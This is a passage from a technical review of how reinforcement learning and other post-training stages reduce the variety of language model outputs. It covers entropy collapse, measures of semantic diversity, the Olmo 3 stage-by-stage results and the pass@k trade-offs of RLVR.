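| GRPO | 1 | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 8 | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-higher | 8 | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 8 | 50.7% | 59.0% |
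| KL-Cov | 8 | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 1 | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Every method beats GRPO with eight updates per batch. But GRPO with one update per batch does about as well as clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, even though its entropy also collapsed to nearly zero. Much of the apparent benefit of preserving entropy could therefore come from fixing the problems of off-policy updates. OPEFO also uses one update per batch, so the fairer comparison is with one-update GRPO, which it beats by 2.3 points, than with eight-update GRPO, which it beats by 6.9.

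The bonus let entropy grow the most and lowered pass@32 the most, even though extra variety should improve that measure. Smaller differences in the table may be unreliable, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they report.

Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy is more useful on some tasks than others. They trained Qwen3-32B separately on AppWorld and on competition maths, with three runs per method. The table gives average scores on AppWorld's harder test set and on AIME 2024, and the change in entropy from the start of training to the best checkpoint. RLOO, an older method, makes one update per batch and compares each answer with the average of the others in its group.

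| Method | AppWorld score | Entropy change | AIME 2024 score | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 49% | +27% | – | – |
| DAPO | 52% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 58% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| REPO-R | 54% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| RLOO | 61% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

On AppWorld, all the methods that raised entropy did better than GRPO. The order was exactly reversed on AIME, where the more entropy a method added, the lower it scored. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 had already been trained heavily on problems like AIME's, which left little to discover, whereas AppWorld required the model to find new ways of working. They also limited AIME answers to 4,096 tokens, which may have penalised rambling. RLOO had the best average on both tests even though it lost a third of its entropy on AppWorld.

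They found that a model's total entropy over a whole training run predicted its accuracy better than its final entropy did. This fits the idea that entropy is useful while a model is searching for solutions and matters less once it has found them. The starting model also matters. With Qwen2.5-32B, entropy collapsed rapidly under RLOO but not under a close relative of GRPO, the opposite of what happened with Qwen3.

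### Learning a second task

If entropy is useful for searching, a model that has lost it should struggle when training moves on to something new. Chen and colleagues cite a mathematical reason from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*: without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient can't exceed twice the policy entropy. A model with almost no entropy therefore gets only tiny updates, whatever the reward.

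Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on competition maths, then training the best checkpoint on AppWorld. They also ran the two tasks in the opposite order. In both orders, models trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task, averaged over three runs, than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R.

Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models for businesses, later repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and different tasks (Becker, Philips and Garg, 2026, *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*). The model was trained on simulated airline and retail customer service, then on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Under GRPO, entropy fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 during the customer service training. REPO-R kept it at about 0.26, and both models did about equally well at customer service. On IFBench, the GRPO model improved at first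 and then got worse, ending with a score of about 0.61, while the REPO-R model was still improving when training stopped. A third run, which raised the entropy target to 0.32 for IFBench only, did better still on IFBench without getting worse at customer service.

So collapse can harm a model in ways that its score on the first task doesn't show. Neither experiment shows why, because the REPO-R models started the second task with more entropy and REPO-R also kept controlling entropy throughout that task. Applying REPO-R to a model whose entropy had already collapsed under GRPO would show whether the lost variety can be recovered.

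### Variety of meaning and character

Most of these experiments measured token entropy and accuracy, and some also measured pass@k. None of these measures distinguishes a new idea from a new wording. Clip-higher loosens the limit on probability increases equally for a rare word that begins a different proof and for a rare synonym.

Unlike the others, Becker and colleagues also compared the texts of answers to the same prompt. Under GRPO, the answers became more repetitive and closer in meaning as entropy fell, while REPO-R with a higher target produced more varied answers. They made the comparison using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, but found that embeddings don't reliably distinguish nearly identical answers.

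Cao and colleagues calculated entropy over meanings instead of tokens, but used it only to sort training problems from easy to hard. They counted two solutions as having the same meaning if they reached the same final answer, so an algebraic solution and a geometric one with the same answer would count as the same. Other methods reward differences in meaning directly or train a model to match a whole distribution of good answers.

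None of these experiments tested whether a model could still play different characters. The methods act only on the text a model writes during training, and these models were solving maths problems, searching for facts, operating apps or serving customers. An entropy bonus on maths problems may keep two approaches to a problem probable, but it gives the model no practice at writing as a novice or a villain.

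## Does lower token entropy mean less varied behaviour?

Lower token entropy does not always mean less varied behaviour. When token entropy falls, a model may have settled on one wording, one idea or one character, and the entropy figure alone is not enough to tell which.

Token entropy and variety of wording often fall together. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several strengths of entropy bonus, one of them negative, and counted how many five-word sequences in its AIME answers were distinct. This measure rose and fell with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that some models had higher average token entropy after RLVR but gave less varied final answers.

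### Two models with the same entropy

Sequence entropy applies the usual entropy formula to whole answers instead of single tokens. It equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over the answers a model might write. Policy entropy is therefore roughly sequence entropy divided by the average length. If token entropy halves while answers become four times as long, sequence entropy doubles.

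Suppose two models answer the request "Name a fruit" in two words, each a single token. The first always names an apple, but opens with "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Possibly", "Say" or "Try", each with a probability of one fifth. The second always opens with "Maybe" and then names an apple, pear, plum, fig or mango, each equally likely. The table compares the five possible answers from each model. The two rows based on embeddings assume a similarity of 0.9 between any two apple answers and 0.6 between answers that name different fruits.

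| Measure | Five phrasings, one fruit | One phrasing, five fruits |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sequence entropy | ln 5 = 1.61 | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Vendi score, using embeddings | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Vendi score, comparing only the fruit | 1 | 5 |

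The first three measures are identical for the two models, although only the second model varies what it recommends. Sequence entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The parts are 0 and ln 5 for the first model, and ln 5 and 0 for the second. Training that lowers sequence entropy may reduce either part.

Wording and meaning are harder to separate in a long solution, because forking tokens such as "however" are part of the wording but can also change the method. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) divides the next-token distribution into scaffolding and content, but also measures when the scaffolding conveys the strategy.

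### How to measure variety of meaning

N-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. It takes little compute to measure, but a synonym raises it as much as a new idea does. It also tends to be lower for longer texts, which reuse common words, so some researchers divide by the number of distinct n-grams they would expect by chance. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used such a correction and found that Olmo 3's wording often stayed varied, or became more varied, while its answers converged in meaning.

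Counting distinct items also doesn't show how evenly a model uses them, so the count can fall while another reasonable measure of variety rises. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own output. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words, but the model used the remaining words more evenly, and an entropy measure that gives extra weight to common words rose by 0.91 bits.

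To measure **embedding distance**, researchers compute an embedding of each answer and average the distance between all pairs. This average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If answers fall into equally large groups that have nothing in common with each other, the average distance is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 measures of diversity on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They separately changed the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several measures outperformed average pairwise distance, the most commonly used, on all three tests. The best overall had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi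 score. Results also depended on the embedding model, and with one designed to detect style, the measures couldn't detect differences in meaning. A study of characters may need embeddings for both style and meaning, since two characters can hold the same opinion but express it in very different styles.

**Entailment-based diversity** uses a classifier to decide whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers that contradict each other count as diverse, and answers that imply each other count as similar. This measure can detect opposing opinions expressed in similar words. However, contradictions may come from a range of coherent viewpoints or from an inconsistent model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found such contradictions in Olmo 3's answers about values and could not determine which explanation was right.

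**Semantic entropy.** Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put answers into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. They add up the probabilities within each cluster and calculate the entropy of the totals:

$$H_{sem} = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s)$$

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Its sequence entropy is 0.94. If we merge the first two answers because they mean the same thing, its semantic entropy is 0.33.

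The result depends on how answers are clustered by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their classifier's decisions by hand and found that it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another, but those answers were short. Deciding whether two long proofs use the same idea is harder. Comparing only final answers, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids this problem but hides differences in method. A small sample can also miss rare meanings.

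**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, wanted a measure that could be read as the effective number of distinct items in a sample. It needs no clusters, only a function $k$ that gives the similarity of any two answers, with identical answers scoring 1. For $n$ answers, these similarities form a matrix $K$. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

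$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Unlike the average distance, it doubles when the number of equally common, wholly dissimilar groups of answers doubles. But its usefulness depends on the similarity function. In the fruit example, the second model's score is 5 if only the fruit matters, but 2.9 with the assumed embeddings, which are similar even for different fruits.

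### Useful variety depends on the task

These measures don't show whether a difference matters to the person asking. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this depends on the request, and distinguishes eight kinds of task.

| Task | Example | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
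| Question with many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one correct answer | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions or methods |
| Question about society or history | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
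| Creative writing | A riddle | Different plots, themes or forms |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Different points of view |

To test this approach, Jain and colleagues showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers to 22 people. Half judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half applied the criterion for that type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. The first group's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in vocabulary, 0.78 with embedding distance, and 0.90 to 0.94 with the judgements of language models given the task's criterion.

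The study left out maths problems because the participants lacked the necessary training. This is an important gap for research on entropy collapse. The automatic judges may be just as good at recognising different methods of solution, but the experiment didn't test this.

Extra randomness did not always produce the right kind of variety. At higher temperatures, models gave about two different answers in five attempts at questions with only one correct answer. On maths problems, asking for a "different" response didn't produce different methods, but when the prompt asked for another strategy, models found two or three in five attempts. A model's usual answers can therefore show less variety than the model can produce.

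Token entropy usually falls during post-training, but in preliminary experiments with DPO and GRPO, Jain and colleagues found that the variety users care about did not necessarily collapse.

### Losing mistakes or losing alternatives

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a reasoning problem has far more invalid solutions than valid ones, so raising sequence entropy tends to spread probability over mistakes. By the same logic, entropy may fall during reinforcement learning simply because the model makes fewer mistakes, and that loss of variety is desirable.

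Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used mazes in *BODHI* to distinguish this from a loss of good alternatives. Each move is left, right, up or down, so there are no synonyms, and a program can check whether a move hits a wall. They trained two small models on 30,000 solved mazes, then gave them reinforcement learning on 12,000 more. After reinforcement learning, the models' routes were concentrated on fewer positions. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy of visited positions fell from 2.34 to 1.81.

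Part of the loss of entropy was clearly an improvement, because both models became more certain in corridors with one way in and one way out, where there is nothing to decide. To test whether valid alternatives had also become less likely, Saha and colleagues changed which moves Qwen3-8B could choose in 500 mazes. The table gives the share it solved.

| Permitted moves | Before reinforcement learning | After |
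|---|---|---|
| All | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Only moves that don't hit a wall | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| All except the next step on the shortest path | 3.8% | 4.6% |

When a program blocked illegal moves for both models, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved far fewer mazes than the earlier one. It should have done at least as well if training had only removed illegal moves, so Saha and colleagues conclude that training also suppressed valid alternatives. Blocking the shortest path cut the trained model's success by about 65% and the earlier model's by 50%, which fits this conclusion, but the success rates are too low to be strong evidence.

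The wall-blocking result is also indirect evidence, since it measures success rather than the number of different routes. The trained model might have explored just as many legal routes but chosen worse ones, for example because the restriction led it into positions it had rarely encountered in training.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back at dead ends from 0.7% to 15.4%, and it did not make the models worse at changing course. A model can therefore become less random and still get better at abandoning a bad route.

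Saha and colleagues found more direct evidence in mathematics. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from several strong models, split the solutions into steps and had a language model merge equivalent steps. This produced a tree for each problem, with a branch wherever solutions took different approaches. At each branch, they could compare a model's preference between two wordings of one step with its preference between two different steps.

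In all four model families tested, the versions trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between different steps than the versions trained to imitate worked solutions. In three families, this effect was larger than the corresponding change for different wordings. The changes were consistent but small. Over a larger set of branches, the average entropy of a choice between two options was only 0.006 to 0.035 lower, out of a possible 0.69. The differences are small partly because the method averages log-probabilities over tokens, which makes strong preferences look milder.

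The final test used 128 continuations from each of 200 points in the trees, grouped by meaning. Reinforcement learning lowered the entropy over these groups by 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and 0.43 for Gemma 3 12B. On average, Qwen3-8B produced about two fewer distinct continuations and Gemma about eight fewer. Reinforcement learning therefore narrowed the range of mathematical ideas in these models as well as their wording. The baseline models had already learned from worked solutions, so the comparison leaves out any variety lost in that earlier stage.

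### Variety between characters

All the measures so far apply to a set of answers to one prompt, so they can detect when those answers become less varied, but not when answers to different prompts become more alike.

Suppose a model plays a child, a chef and a sailor, and each is equally likely to be asked to name a fruit. In the first model, the child always says apple, the chef always says fig and the sailor always says lime. In the second, every character picks one of the three at random. In the third, everyone says apple. Mutual information measures how much the character reveals about the answer:

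$$I(\text{character}; \text{answer}) = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{character})$$

The first term is the entropy of all the answers pooled together, and the second is the average entropy within each character's answers.

| Model | Entropy within a prompt | Entropy of pooled answers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each character has its own fixed answer | 0 | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
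| All characters share the same mixture | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0 |
| All characters give the same fixed answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training could turn the second model into either the first or the third, and entropy within a prompt would fall from ln 3 to zero both times. The characters would become perfectly distinguishable by their answers if it became the first, but would remain indistinguishable if it became the third. Researchers therefore cannot tell from entropy within a prompt alone whether a model has lost characters. The variety of the pooled answers is not enough either, because it is the same for the first two models. Researchers need to vary the character and compare the answers within and between prompts.

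Srivastava proves a similar result for collision probability, the chance that two random draws are the same. The collision probability of pooled draws equals the average collision probability within each context minus a term for how much the contexts differ. At 200 points in passages from four books, with a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would choose the same next token twice about 90% of the time. When the distributions for all 200 points were pooled, two draws would match only 2% of the time. The contexts were passages rather than characters, but they show how a real model can be almost deterministic at each point and still vary greatly between points.

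*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern on a small scale. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Its answer depended on the prompt but hardly varied when the same prompt was repeated. When asked to describe the distribution instead, the model correctly gave 70% and 30%.

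They also had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as people described by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. Each description fits many real people who disagree, so a faithful simulation should give varied answers. The low entropy here is a real loss of variety within a prompt, even if the model still distinguishes between the people it is asked to play. About 46% of the pooled answers would have had to change to match real surveys. Asking the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly reduced this to 22%, so the model still encoded some of the variety its answers lacked.

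Conversely, a model's writing can vary for reasons that have little to do with the character it is playing. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) collected several pieces of writing from each of many simulated people and calculated how much of the variation in seven features of the text came from differences between those people. The average share was about 51% for Qwen3-4B and 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her, so most of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's writing was noise rather than a difference between characters.

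Even mutual information can mislead. If a pirate begins every answer with "Arr" but otherwise agrees with everyone else, he can be identified from the full text but not from his opinions. Mutual information is also still ln 3 if the child always says fig and the chef always says apple, whether or not those answers suit them. A convincing test therefore also has to check that each answer fits its character. It can only detect the loss of characters it includes.

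## Which stage of post-training removes the most variety?

In Olmo 3, an open model family, supervised fine-tuning removed far more of the variety among answers than reinforcement learning did. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the loss using the copies of the model that its developers release after each training stage. They found that no stage removes a fixed amount. The amount seems to depend on the stage's training data and on how much variety the model still has when the stage begins.

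### Three ways to train the same base model

The comparison covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters: one base model and 12 that descend from it.

- The three Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO follows, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.
- The three Instruct models answer directly. This line starts from the Think model as it stood after SFT and adds a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
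- The six RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks, from solving equations to writing stories, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They deleted any reasoning text and compared only the final answers. They measured diversity mainly by the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

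| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, which means 16 answers from a final model had less variety than two completely different answers.

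The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct was trained from the Think model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. The second round of supervised fine-tuning raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused both the largest loss of variety in the study and the largest recovery.

Reinforcement learning looks slightly more important when its effect is measured as a share of the diversity left by the earlier stages. It raised that diversity by about an eighth in the Think line and cut it by about an eighth in the Instruct line.

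### Why the same method has different effects

The Think line lost variety on every task, from 45% on IF-Eval to 80% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this large loss to the line having learned from only two teacher models and picked up their narrow range of answers. If they are right, more varied examples would explain the recovery in the Instruct line.

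This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning text and added examples of calling software functions. A direct test would vary the number of teachers and keep everything else the same.

Their second explanation is that a stage's effect depends on how much variety the model has when the stage begins. If a model has already become uniform, the preferred and rejected answers in DPO may both be close to what it would write anyway, so the updates are small. This would explain why DPO removed 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. Similarly, the Think model had little variety left to lose when reinforcement learning began. Because that stage had no KL penalty, it may also have been free to bring back good answers that SFT and DPO had made rare.

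The amount of SFT matters as well as its content, because enough SFT can remove most of a model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints before any reinforcement learning. Token entropy was 0.281 in the checkpoint with the least SFT, 0.184 after a moderate amount, and 0.024 after the most. The checkpoint with the most SFT solved slightly more MATH-500 problems on the first attempt than the moderately trained one (15.8% compared with 15.2%), but gained less from further attempts.

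Both Olmo 3 lines finished with about a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when the loss happens and how sharp it is, but not how much diversity remains. Two lines are a small sample, especially since both went through the same first round of SFT.

### The exception on GSM8K

Reinforcement learning did remove a lot of variety on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Instruct line lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, by far the largest loss from reinforcement learning on any task. Part of this loss reversed a 21-point gain from DPO, but the final model was still 16 points below its level after SFT.

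The average distance between correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074 while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so fewer mistakes can't account for the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated probability on the most common correct strategy. But the same stage raised accuracy on geometry problems from 23% to 43% and left diversity almost unchanged. Even within mathematics, reinforcement learning on checkable answers can evidently improve a model with or without narrowing its answers.

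### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in diversity among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. This ratio is a rough estimate of how much of the loss was real narrowing rather than the removal of errors. MBPP and HumanEval test models on writing short Python programs.

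| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

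The paper's summary gives lower shares, most noticeably 38% for MBPP, but it also ranks IF-Eval highest and HumanEval lowest. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work, so losing it was an improvement. On most of the other tasks, the trained model also gave a narrower range of correct answers.

These shares are also approximate because diversity among correct answers is defined only for problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model's figures therefore cover fewer and probably easier problems than the Instruct model's.

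The narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. Doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, which left less room for improvement, and its answers were so alike that voting among them added almost no information.

### Switching off the reasoning

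Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give uniform answers because they reason to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty block of reasoning, which made the models answer at once. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but diversity barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not in the format of its output, and that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore variety.

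The detailed results support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, the diversity of its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also became much worse. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it. Much of the extra variety may therefore have come from bad summaries. These models were also not used to answering without reasoning, so the test is weak evidence about a model that has learned to answer both with and without it.

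### Contested values and stories

Losing variety matters most where people reasonably want different answers. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, both lines lost 78% of the base model's diversity. SFT accounted for 75 percentage points in the Think line and 65 in the Instruct line. Reinforcement learning changed diversity by one point in each. On story prompts, both lines lost 63%, again mostly during SFT, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

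The final Think and Instruct models did write better stories, which GPT-4.1 mini preferred to the base model's 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety in stories, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories only about half the time. They weren't rewarded for writing good fiction, so this result is not evidence that reinforcement learning for better stories would preserve variety.

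Embedding distance also can't show which viewpoints disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could lose a viewpoint while its answers stayed varied, or keep the viewpoints that matter while its answers looked uniform.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured viewpoints directly, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours personal independence and one that favours the group. They then trained models to prefer one side of six such cultural divides. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the trained side dominant, even on topics left out of training, and made the models worse at taking the other side when instructed to.

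With one-sided data, any of these methods can narrow a model's views. The experiments don't show which method narrows them most, because there is no common scale for the strength of the training, and because Dierking and colleagues ran DPO and RLHF on different models.

### Would more reinforcement learning change the result?

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly affects variety, because these models learned little on many of the tasks, and a model whose behaviour has barely changed will usually be about as varied as before. On GSM8K, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

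One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, solved 66% of HumanEval, up from less than 20% for the base model, and its answers were slightly more varied overall. The embedding distance between its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071, although their structure differed almost as much as before. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains without a general collapse in variety, at least on this task.

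The average also hides some larger losses. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models had only about half the base model's embedding distance. But their Vendi scores hardly fell, so the size of the real change is uncertain.

The type of reward may explain some of the differences between these models. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the first code model kept 88%. But the code model with longer training was more varied than the first on all eight tasks outside reasoning and code, so the type of reward can't explain all of the differences.

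Several features of the study limit what it implies for the largest models:

- **Scale.** All the models have 7 billion parameters, and longer runs of reinforcement learning might remove variety that this stage left in place.
- **Order.** SFT came first, so it had the first chance to remove variety. The small effect of a later stage doesn't show that it would have been harmless earlier.
- **Final answers.** In a reasoning model, reinforcement learning also acts on the long text before the answer, which Karouzos and colleagues deleted. Saha and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of ideas in mathematical solutions.
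- **Temperature.** Karouzos and colleagues checked a second temperature only for the base model. At its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1, its average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the main comparison may understate the losses.

The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning isn't always the main cause of uniform answers, but much weaker evidence about what happens when reinforcement learning makes up most of post-training.

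### Why earlier research blamed reinforcement learning

An influential earlier experiment found a large loss of variety at the reinforcement learning stage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and embedding distance than after SFT alone. There was no meaningful difference on a third measure, which used a classifier to detect contradictions between summaries.

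The comparison didn't include a base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. The two studies may also be compatible. Kirk and colleagues used about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries for SFT, whereas two models wrote all the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, so the LLaMA model may have started reinforcement learning with much more variety to lose. Kirk and colleagues also used a reward model, while Olmo 3 used checkable rewards.

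Increasing their KL penalty, which used the SFT model as its reference, made the summaries of each post even less varied, as well as worse, though one might expect the penalty to protect variety. On a second task, following instructions, they saw no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspected that their measures were unsuitable for such long answers.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, which comes closer to testing whether a model sounds the same in every context. RLHF reduced this variety too, but only slightly. When they instead generated 16 summaries of each post with the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, variety across posts did not fall on the measures of wording and embedding distance, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the loss. This is early evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's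 style more uniform across prompts, though summarizing requires a much narrower range of styles than playing different characters.

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of token predictions and the diversity of whole outputs differently. Which stage appears to remove the most variety can therefore depend on which kind of diversity is measured.

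### Similar answers from different models

Models from different developers also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to 25 models, 50 times each. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

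Jiang and colleagues did not trace this similarity to a training stage. They mention pretraining data, alignment and contamination with AI-generated text as possible causes. The Olmo 3 results suggest one way SFT could contribute. If several developers train their models on answers from the same few teachers, those models may resemble each other as well as their teachers, though neither study tested this.

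Models do repeat themselves, but the similarity scores also exaggerate how often they have the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. Two answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on the method used to identify different ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original experiments.

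It is also unclear whether people would be more original than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers involved a river, but that metaphor is ancient and common among people too. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Assigning a character in the prompt made the models' most common idea less frequent, but there was no clear evidence that it increased the variety of ideas in their answers. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, their answers spread out in embedding space. Across 12 topics, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant.

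## Does reinforcement learning lose solutions the base model could find?

Reinforcement learning often loses some solutions the base model could find. With one attempt per problem, models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their base models on most reasoning tests, but with hundreds of attempts the base models often solve more problems. Researchers disagree about whether this means reinforcement learning adds no new ability.

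Their results mix three effects. Reweighting raises the frequency of solutions that the base model already finds. Loss makes some of those solutions so rare that hundreds of attempts no longer produce them. A new ability lets the trained model find solutions that the base model practically never finds. The base model could still write them in principle because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the softmax function gives every token some probability.

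### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the rates are 90% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51.3% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate, while pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on how many problems have a success rate well above $1/k$. With 256 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first problem at least once, whether its success rate per attempt is 30% or 90%.

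This can happen even if training never penalises a correct solution to the second problem. A group of eight base-model answers to that problem has only a 15% chance of including a correct one, and a group without one gives GRPO no learning signal. Updates on the first problem change the same weights, and may make the model more likely to use an approach that fails on the second.

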